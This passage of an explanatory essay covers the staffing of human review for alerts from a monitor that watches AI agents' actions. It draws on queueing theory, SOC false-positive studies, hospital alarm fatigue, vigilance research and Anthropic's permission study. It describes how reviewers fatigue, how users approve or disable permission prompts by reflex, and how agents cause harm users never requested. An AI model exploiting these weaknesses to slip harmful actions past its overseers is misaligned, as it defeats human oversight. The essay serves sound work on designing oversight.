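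The last column is calculated with Little's law, by which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. At 70%, 4.2 alerts an hour multiplied by 0.56 hours gives 2.3. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, so a manager can use it without knowing how irregular the arrivals are. If a team closes 20 alerts an hour and usually has 60 open, an alert stays open for three hours on average.

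The single-reviewer formula needs stronger assumptions. Alerts must arrive independently and at random, the reviewer must take them in order, and review times must vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every alert took exactly ten minutes to review, the average wait before the reviewer opened an alert at 70% utilisation would fall from 23 minutes to 12.

An average also hides the slow cases. Under the same assumptions, the average alert takes 33 minutes at 70% utilisation, but one in 20 takes more than 100 minutes. If an agent's action begins to do harm after an hour, the company needs to know what share of alerts takes longer than an hour.

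### Teams, shifts and bursts

Reviewers who share one queue do much better than the table suggests. If each of the company's 12 reviewers had a separate queue, an alert would wait about three hours on average before anyone opened it. If they share a queue and each takes the next alert when free, the average wait is about 12 minutes, though the reviewers are just as busy. With 17 reviewers, the average wait falls to seconds. Sharing a queue works only if any reviewer can judge any alert. A bank that needs different specialists for credit decisions and identity checks has two small queues, however large its team is.

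Shift work divides a team in a similar way. If the agents work around the clock and the company's 12 reviewers cover all 24 hours, only three are reading at any moment, and the average wait rises to about 54 minutes. With 17 reviewers, about four would be reading at a time, and the average wait would fall to about four minutes.

On these figures, 12 reviewers might be enough for a single daytime shift. But the calculation still assumes that alerts arrive independently, and often they don't. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who worked in seven SOCs. One described a sudden flood of network diagnostic messages that the analysts had to investigate. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them.

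Suppose a similar change gives the invented company 100 extra alerts at once. Its 12 reviewers can judge 72 alerts an hour and already receive 68 an hour during the working day, so they can clear only four of the extra alerts an hour. Clearing all 100 would take them about 25 working hours, or more than four days. Seventeen reviewers can judge 102 an hour and would catch up in about three hours. This difference in recovery time is a stronger reason for the larger team than the average wait.

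Regular peaks cause the same problem. If half of the day's alerts arrive in two hours, perhaps because employees start their agents' tasks in the morning, all 17 reviewers are fully occupied for those two hours, even though their average utilisation for the day is only 67%. Moving two people's shifts to cover the peak might help more than hiring two people, but a manager who looks only at the daily average won't see this.

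A simulation is more useful than a formula when arrivals are this uneven. A discrete-event simulation generates tasks at realistic times, gives each a realistic duration and tracks the queue through a shift. Nneji and Cummings built one for the US Federal Railroad Administration to study railway dispatchers' workload (*A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance*, 2024). They used data from a company with separate desks for freight and commuter trains, modelled three shift schedules, and examined how more automation or more traffic would change the workload. A SOC that records when alerts arrive and how long each one takes could simulate its analysts' workload in the same way.

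### The evidence for a limit near 70%

The 70% figure in these calculations comes from research on supervisory control, in which a person gives occasional instructions to machines that otherwise run themselves. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define utilisation as the share of operating time that a person spends engaged in a task. They report that several studies have found significantly worse performance when utilisation is above 70%.

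*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) describes some of the research on how utilisation affects performance. In 1978 David Schmidt used air traffic control simulations and a queueing model, and found that delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse once their utilisation exceeded 70%. A 2010 experiment with drones found the same limit.

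The similar figures from different tasks are encouraging, but Schmidt's result doesn't show that people judge less well above 70% utilisation. The queueing formula shows that delays rise quickly at high utilisation even if the worker never tires or makes a mistake. His result is still a good reason to keep spare capacity. The missile study is more relevant to whether judgement gets worse, though redirecting missiles is very different from reading an agent's logs.

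In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, the probability of an error rose steadily, from roughly 28% at a utilisation of one-third to 36% at 90%, with no sudden change at 70%. The participants were 28 students with no experience of air traffic control, who set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of different lengths. Utilisation depended on how long the student had been working since the last break, so the rise may partly reflect time without rest and is weak evidence about a reviewer who is busy at the same level all day. Each trial also lasted no more than 20 minutes.

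Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a "gross measure" because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. An analyst who spends 70% of the day on one difficult investigation has the same utilisation as one who spends 70% of it closing 200 simple alerts. The time people seem busy can also differ from the time their work requires. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) gave people long missions with simulated unmanned vehicles and very little to do, and they kept themselves much busier than the task required. A manager who measures how busy reviewers look may therefore overestimate their workload on a quiet day.

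Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know how many vehicles one person can control, and their answer adds a delay that ordinary queueing formulas leave out. An earlier model used only the time a vehicle can be left alone and the time the operator needs to deal with it. They added the time it waits for attention:

number of vehicles = time left alone / (time to deal with it + waiting time) + 1

If a vehicle can run unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person could in theory control ten. If each vehicle also waits two minutes for the operator, the number falls to four. Vehicles wait partly because the operator is busy with another one and partly because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. In tests with four simulated drones, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of failure to notice. The reduction was still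 36% in a highly automated version where the operator only handled exceptions.

*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a test of 74 people in which vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. The paper's simulation predicted performance more accurately once it included this effect. A queueing formula that assumes reviewers are equally prompt at every level of utilisation may therefore underestimate waits when utilisation is high. The problem is probably smaller for reviewers who open alerts from a list than for people who have to spot trouble on a live display.

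There is no agreed figure for how many vehicles one person can oversee, even when the vehicles are similar. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study from Coventry University, notes that estimates range from two automated vehicles per person to twelve. It attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments that mixed watching vehicles with intervening in their operation. The researchers therefore had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles without intervening. In TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*, the researchers say five is a workable number. The figure would presumably be lower for someone who also had to take control.

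For a team that reviews alerts, 70% is a sensible first estimate. The company could plan for it, measure how long alerts wait and how often reviewers are wrong, and then adjust the team. The estimate is too rough to serve as a cutoff between safe and dangerous.

### False alarms and benign triggers

So far we have treated every alert as either true or false, but SOC analysts often receive alerts that are correct and still need no response. A lead analyst at one SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of its alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The researchers asked other analysts what they meant by a false positive and found that they used the term for two different things.

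Alahmadi and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean an alert with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but that the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore. For example, a tool may correctly warn that a computer runs a vulnerable version of Java, but the company may need that version for an old program. The company will get the same warning from every computer that has that version.

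The researchers concluded that most of the false positives were benign triggers, including most of those in the widely quoted 99% figure. This is plausible, and an incident responder at another SOC agreed, but the conclusion is based on interviews with analysts, and nobody counted the alerts. Benign triggers can also be hard to tell apart from actual false positives. One analyst had a customer who sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale raised an alert about an attack. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but the analyst blamed it for ignoring the context.

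False alarms and benign triggers both take up a reviewer's time, so both belong in the staffing calculation. To reduce false alarms, the company needs a better monitor, while reducing benign triggers requires information that the monitor doesn't have, such as a list of approved programs or advance notice of a change to the network.

Suppose 300 of the invented company's 400 false alerts come from one clean-up job that its agents run every night with permission. If the company records that permission as an exception, about 108 alerts remain. Reading them takes 18 hours and requires five reviewers instead of 17. But a harmful deletion during the clean-up might now pass without an alert, so the company should limit the exception to particular files and a particular time, and give it an expiry date. Silencing a warning also doesn't fix the problem behind it. For example, an organisation that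 ignores warnings about old versions of Java still has the vulnerability.

The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may help explain why two studies disagree. In Alahmadi and colleagues' initial survey of 20 SOC practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. An earlier study by Faris Bugra Kokulu and colleagues reported that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. If some analysts count benign triggers as false positives and others see them as a normal part of the job, the two groups could give opposite answers about similar queues.

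### Surveys of alert volume

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of practitioners reported receiving fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some, all at large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts, reported more than 100,000. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The survey had 20 respondents, whom the researchers reached through their own contacts, so these figures can't describe SOCs in general. But they show how much SOCs differ, and that a precision near the invented company's 2% is plausible.

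Surveys by security companies are much larger and people quote them more often. IBM's *Alert fatigue reduction with AI agents* repeats figures from a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts conducted by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. According to the survey, SOC teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them.

These numbers are weak evidence. Vectra benefits if customers think they have too many alerts, and the numbers come from analysts, who may not know how many alerts their whole team receives. If a few teams receive over 100,000 alerts a day, the average is also a poor guide to a typical SOC.

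It is also unclear what counts as an alert. The practitioners who helped Alahmadi and colleagues prepare their survey distinguished between "alerts" from individual security tools and "alarms" from software that combines related alerts. If 50 alerts about one infected laptop become one alarm, a SOC could report a count of 50 or 1.

"Ignored" is just as ambiguous. It might mean that nobody opened the alert, that an analyst recognised a benign trigger and closed it in two seconds, or that software filtered it out under a rule the team had agreed on. It might also mean a failure like the one at the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a security tool detected the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. If a survey puts this case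 in the same category as a routine Java warning, we can't tell from it how much danger the 67% represents.

The number of reviewers a SOC needs depends on how long each alert takes to review, as well as on the number of alerts. At 70% utilisation, a SOC would need 178 reviewers for 4,484 alerts if each took ten minutes, but three if each took ten seconds. A company planning its own staffing would learn more from two ordinary weeks of its own records than from an alert total, if those records showed when each alert arrived, how many minutes someone spent on it and why it was closed.

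## What frequent alerts and false alarms do to reviewers

The staffing figures for the invented company are based on the assumption that a reviewer judges the last alert of the day as accurately as the first. People who work with alarms often doubt this, usually citing "alert fatigue", but the term covers three problems that need different remedies.

The simplest effect of frequent alerts is overload. An analyst who receives 60 alerts but has time to review only 40 must skip some or skim them all, however accurate the monitor is. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of alerts would help.

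False alarms can make reviews worse even when analysts have plenty of time. An analyst who has just closed 49 false alerts has good reason to expect the 50th to be false too, and may look at it less carefully. Hiring more analysts doesn't change this, because each still sees the same proportion of false alerts, so the company needs a more precise monitor.

Reviewers who answer the same request over and over begin to answer out of habit. A programmer who has approved the same test command 50 times may click "yes" on the 51st request before reading it. The company could stop asking for approval of that command, or ask once for a whole batch.

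A badly tuned monitor usually raises many alerts at once, most of them false and many about the same thing. So if analysts at a busy SOC ignore alerts, a manager can't tell from that alone what to fix. The most useful studies hold one factor constant while another changes.

### Crying wolf

People respond less often, or later, to an alarm that has frequently been wrong. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People acted on roughly that share of the alarms.

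This habit, known as probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who can't check the alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who acts on every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who acts on a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). At the invented company, where 2% of alerts are true, a reviewer who matched that rate would open about 8 of the day's 408 alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would find a true one about every six days, although the monitor raises eight true alerts a day.

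Most reviewers can check alarms, however, and false alarms make them check more. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and separated people who acted on an alarm immediately from people who first looked at other information. For every 10-point rise in an alarm's precision, the share of alarms that people accepted without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. A SOC would want its analysts to check more, provided they have the time and the information. Layman and Roden note that when alarms give too little information to confirm them, people tend to accept them all or ignore them all.

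An alarm system also affects people while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance (responding when a warning sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it doesn't). He had already suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. A programmer who stops reading an agent's commands because the monitor has raised no alert is relying on the monitor. A reviewer in a separate team sees only the alerts, so their compliance matters most, but everyone else in the company may be relying on the absence of alerts.

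The distinction matters when someone sets the monitor's threshold. A more sensitive setting produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so people may comply less but rely more. Wickens and Colcombe tested this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* with student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. It made as many false alarms as misses in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second.

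With more false alarms, the pilots complied less readily, but they judged collisions more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses. That conclusion may not apply to systems with much higher false alarm rates. In the simplest version of the task, the share of alerts that were false rose only from 22% to 28%, far below the 98% at the invented company.

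In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with automation than without it when it is right less than about 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold nearer 75% and add that people may keep depending on automation that falls below it.

"Reliability" here means accuracy, which also counts correct silences, but managers could easily misread this figure as a minimum precision. The invented company's monitor classifies 99.6% of actions correctly, so it easily meets the threshold even though 98% of its alerts are false. The threshold makes more sense in experiments like the one with pilots, where about half of the aircraft were on a collision course, than in a SOC, where attacks are rare.

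### The same number of alerts, with more false ones

Layman and Roden's experiment comes closest to testing how false alarms affect security analysts. They recruited 52 volunteers through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and decided which of 50 alarms to escalate to a senior colleague.

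The alarms concerned "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. An attacker may have stolen the password, or the user may have connected through a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from another country. Roden and Layman based the alarms on real ones from the university's systems. A written guide listed typical travel times and explained what to look for.

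The researchers randomly assigned people to see 50% or 86% false alarms. They did not tell anyone how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right. They excluded one person who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of true alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
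| Share of true alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of the escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Because both groups judged the same number of alarms, at their own pace, the comparison separates the effect of false alarms from overload.

In the paper, "sensitivity" means the share of true alarms that a person escalated, which is the reviewer's recall. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two groups, but this is a weak test because the second group had only seven true alarms, so missing one lowered a person's score by 14 points. The means differ by more than the medians do, so false alarms may have moderately reduced sensitivity, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

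Precision fell by 47 percentage points, a relative fall of nearly 60%. (The paper's abstract says "47% lower", but that is the difference in percentage points.) This fall looks much more alarming, but it doesn't necessarily show that false alarms made people much worse at judging, because precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the person, just as a monitor's precision depends on the base rate.

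A hypothetical reviewer escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. Given 25 true and 25 false alarms, the reviewer escalates on average 20 true ones and 5 false ones, a precision of 80%. Given 7 true and 43 false alarms, the same reviewer, escalating at the same rates, passes on an average of 5.6 true ones and 8.6 false ones, and precision falls to 39%. The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%, both close to 39%, so the changed mix of alarms could account for nearly all of the fall in precision.

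People in both groups judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, which supports this explanation. The means in the table also imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second group 23%. People in the second group escalated more false alarms, about ten each compared with seven, because they had more to judge. One member of the second group wrote that they had escalated many doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed, but the group as a whole doesn't seem to have been more cautious than the first.

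Whatever its cause, the lower precision wastes more of the time of the senior analyst who receives the escalations. One escalated case in five is a false alarm at 80% precision, compared with two in three at 33%.

The extra time is better evidence that false alarms changed how people worked. People took 15.6 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21.4 in the second. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group made more effort to verify each alarm, or saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. The mix of true and false alarms may matter here too, because false alarms may take longer to judge. If a false alarm took about 24 seconds and a true one about 8, the mix could explain the whole difference. Layman and Roden had not compared the times for true and false alarms, and recommended doing so.

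Either way, a company that makes its monitor more precise may spend less time on each alert as well as having fewer of them. The size of the saving is uncertain, since most security alerts take far longer than 20 seconds to review. The experiment also didn't test the effect of months of false alarms, since everyone finished within an hour. The two groups gave similar ratings of their workload and frustration.

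### Does a reviewer improve on the detector?

If reviewers can still judge alerts well despite false alarms, their review should make a detector's output more useful. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, tested this at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Attackers targeted five computer networks over four days. The researchers compared the alarms from an intrusion detection system with the verdicts of a system administrator who used it, and interviewed the administrator about how they reached those verdicts.

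The administrator significantly raised the share of alarms that corresponded to attacks without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack. This is encouraging, and live attacks are a more realistic test than a list of prepared alarms. But a drop in detection may still matter even if it isn't statistically significant, and one administrator's performance on five networks is limited evidence of how others would do.

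Suppose reviewers at the invented company also escalate 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. From 8.3 true and 400 false alerts a day, they would pass on about 6.6 true ones and 80 false ones. Their review would raise precision from 2% to nearly 8% and leave investigators at the next step with 87 cases a day instead of 408.

But the reviewers also close 1.7 true alerts a day, so the company now catches 66% of harmful actions instead of the 83% the monitor catches. Reviewers who see only alerts can lower the monitor's catch rate but can't raise it. The gain is still worthwhile if the investigators could not have handled 408 cases.

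### One dangerous command in a long session

A permission request is a crude kind of alert. When Claude Code asks its user to approve one command after another, the requests are frequent, look alike and nearly always concern something harmless. A user who approves them carelessly may be experiencing all three parts of alert fatigue.

In Anthropic's permission study, 13.6% of the paid testers refused the dangerous command in their session, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only the text of the request had changed, so approving it did no harm.

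Anthropic reports how many commands only the monitor or only the person stopped, and subtraction gives the other combinations.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the people's refusals to the monitor's would have stopped only six more commands. People refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Six cases are too few to measure this well, but they suggest that a company can't assume its people will catch what its monitor misses.

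The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, while the monitor's rate stayed level. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, then by the end of the session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous request than a harmless one. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing real work.

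Repetition is the obvious explanation for the decline, but long sessions also make people tired and impatient to finish. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Choosing the position of the dangerous command at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

The study was large, and the gap between people and software is too wide to be due to chance. Anthropic's commercial interest and the artificial codebase are still reasons for caution. The testers also approved unfiltered requests, whereas a reviewer at the invented company would see only flagged actions, each with a reason. The 13.6% figure is therefore a warning about routine approval, but a poor estimate of how such a reviewer would perform.

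Anthropic reports that, in real use rather than an artificial setting, users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they catch. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a careful user should also approve nearly all requests if nearly all commands are harmless. At the invented company's base rate, if every action needed approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

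The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as evidence that they examine other kinds of request more carefully. They probably do, since plans come up less often and deal with something users care about. But people also reject plans because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the 39% reflects disagreement as well as care. A company that wants real decisions from its staff would still do better to ask them about plans than about every command.

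Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated monitor involved harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

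This is weaker evidence than the permission study because users chose their own mode. People who use manual approval may do riskier work or have less experience with agents. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if its users suffered just as much damage. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions.

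### Nurses and bedside alarms

Hospitals have studied these problems for longer, and with staff whose decisions have real consequences. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, during which bedside monitors raised 5,070 alarms. Reviewers watched the recordings and decided whether each alarm was valid, meaning it described the child's condition correctly, and whether it was actionable, meaning it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

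In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a child's condition were valid, but only 13% were actionable. Most of the rest were valid but needed no action, like a SOC's benign triggers. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable, slightly below the 2% of alerts that are true at the invented company.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted how many non-actionable alarms the same child's monitors had raised in the previous two hours. A statistical model gave these average response times:

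| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In the raw data for the ward, however, the median response was 9.8 minutes after few such alarms and 8.3 minutes after 80 or more, so the typical response was no slower. The slow responses, which are the dangerous ones, did take longer. Nurses answered three-quarters of alarms within about 18 minutes in the first group and within 58 minutes in the last. An average or a median alone would hide this difference.

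Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for other causes. A child with 80 alarms may have been sicker, and the nurse may have been busy with another patient. The nurse may also have checked the child a few minutes earlier and had good reason to think the next alarm was harmless. Waiting may then be sensible, though it will sometimes be wrong.

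*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) was a larger follow-up study. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it covered 38 nurses, 100 children, 551 hours of video and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response time depended partly on how long the nurse had already worked, how severe the child's condition was and how many patients each nurse had. False alarms therefore explain only part of the delay, and better staffing might speed up responses even if the monitors stayed the same.

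### Repeated reminders in clinics

When family doctors and nurse practitioners open a patient's record, software may remind them to offer a vaccine or order a test. It may also warn them about a drug they prescribe. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years.

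The researchers tested two explanations. One was overload, which included the amount of work, complex patients and uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, a decline in people's response to an alert as it becomes familiar. There were over a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the researchers treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

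The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, and clinicians typically accepted about one in five. Acceptance rates were 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. If additional reminders cause the lower acceptance, adding one can slightly reduce the total number that clinicians act on. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14% and the average to 0.56.

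Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits per year. This doesn't show that time pressure is harmless, because a clinician who works two hectic days a week may see fewer patients in a year than a colleague who works five quiet days.

They also found no general decline in response to new reminders. Of the six reminders they could follow for long enough, only one, for flu vaccines, had a response that peaked early and then fell, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, while those who accepted it the first time overrode 52%. Often they would have been right to override the repeats, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in May.

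The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not tell good overrides from bad ones. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, which might mean that they missed thousands of dangers or that thousands of the warnings were pointless. Other causes, such as differences between their patients, could also explain the differences between clinicians. The study gives a hospital good reason to remove repeated reminders first, but the hospital would then have to check whether clinicians responded better to the remaining ones.

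### Where the laboratory and the field agree

In both experiments and hospital studies, people respond less often, or later, to alarms that seldom require action. The shared finding is more convincing because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. Researchers can assign false alarms at random in experiments, but the experiments are short and participants risk little. Hospital studies observe nurses and doctors who have a great deal at stake, but false alarms there come with sicker patients and busier shifts, which could also affect how staff respond.

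There is also fairly good evidence on the effect of the number of messages. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that busier or less attentive people happened to receive more messages, though forgetting a bulletin is less serious than ignoring an alarm.

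It is less certain whether people respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, but the clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over months. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. How soon a request returns may matter, since a programmer may see nearly identical requests minutes apart, while a doctor sees a reminder again with a different patient.

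Studies in both settings provide little evidence that false alarms make people worse at telling true alerts from false ones. Layman and Roden found no clear loss, and the hospital studies mostly measured speed or acceptance. A manager can't infer from quick closures that reviewers have lost their judgement, because the reviewers may be deciding, sometimes correctly, that most alerts don't deserve much time.

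Field studies also show that people turn alarms off, which an experiment with a fixed list of alerts can't show. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture, and some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms because nurses could not cope with them. Programmers do this too. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let almost any command through.

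People who have turned off alerts may also stop complaining about them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on their system's useless alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This system would therefore score well on a survey that measured only how tired staff felt.

The invented company can learn more from its own logs. If reviewers close alerts faster on busy days, overload is the likely cause. If they are slower to open alerts from a rule that is nearly always wrong, even on quiet days, the company should fix the rule. If they spend 30 seconds on the first request of a session and two seconds on the fortieth, the company should send fewer requests. It should also list every exception and "don't ask again" setting, and who created each one, because a count of ignored alerts won't include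 those that these settings suppress.

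## What rare threats and dependable automation do to reviewers

Removing most false alarms gives reviewers more time for each alert and more reason to take it seriously. But it also leads to different mistakes, because people monitor poorly when almost nothing happens, and they check software less the better it works.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising an automated industrial plant is so hard. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

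Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An industrial plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators don't closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

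Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer. The plant uses the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if the plant automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it has given the operator an "impossible task". Reviewers at the invented company are in a better position. The company uses its monitor because there are so many actions to check, and a person with ten minutes and the right background may well judge a single action better than the monitor does.

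Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day without trouble. At 408 alerts a day, the company's reviewers would know after an hour without alerts that something had broken. If the company reduced the number to ten a day, an hour without alerts would be normal, so the company would need a separate automatic check that the monitor was still running.

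### How attention declines during a watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected less as their watch went on. He reproduced the problem with a clock test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond whenever it took a rare double step. Their detection rate fell markedly within about half an hour. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement, a term that also covers slowing responses. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that later experiments found a decline after as little as five minutes on demanding tasks.

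One of the two main explanations, the underload account, is that watching is so monotonous that attention drifts to other things. Early versions attributed this to falling arousal, but as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out, that doesn't explain why people find such tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions, which emphasise mind-wandering, deal with this objection better.

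According to the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites evidence that attention declines more steeply in harder tasks, and that lack of sleep seems to make this worse. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) calls this the predominant view but considers the question open. It tested a third theory, that people keep their mental resources but gradually lose control over where they direct them, and found that control declined along with detection.

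If reviewers on a quiet shift are understimulated, a manager might keep them alert by giving them some extra work, but if watching has worn them out, extra work would make matters worse. Regular breaks make sense under either explanation.

Researchers also disagree about how much the decrement matters outside the laboratory. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists reports of it from air traffic control, nuclear power plants, video surveillance and baggage screening. But the human-factors psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters partly create the decrement by making people watch dull displays on the experimenters' terms. Airport security officers in the United States review X-ray images for at most 30 minutes at a time, which fits the laboratory results, but Speed, Silva and colleagues could not establish where that limit came from. Their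 paper, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, proposes ways to measure whether it is right.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in classic vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a baggage or medical image stays on the screen until the person moves on. An alert in a queue stays there too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for a minute usually loses only a minute. The vigilance decrement is a bigger danger for someone on the loop who has to catch problems on a live display as they happen.

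### Missing what is rarely there

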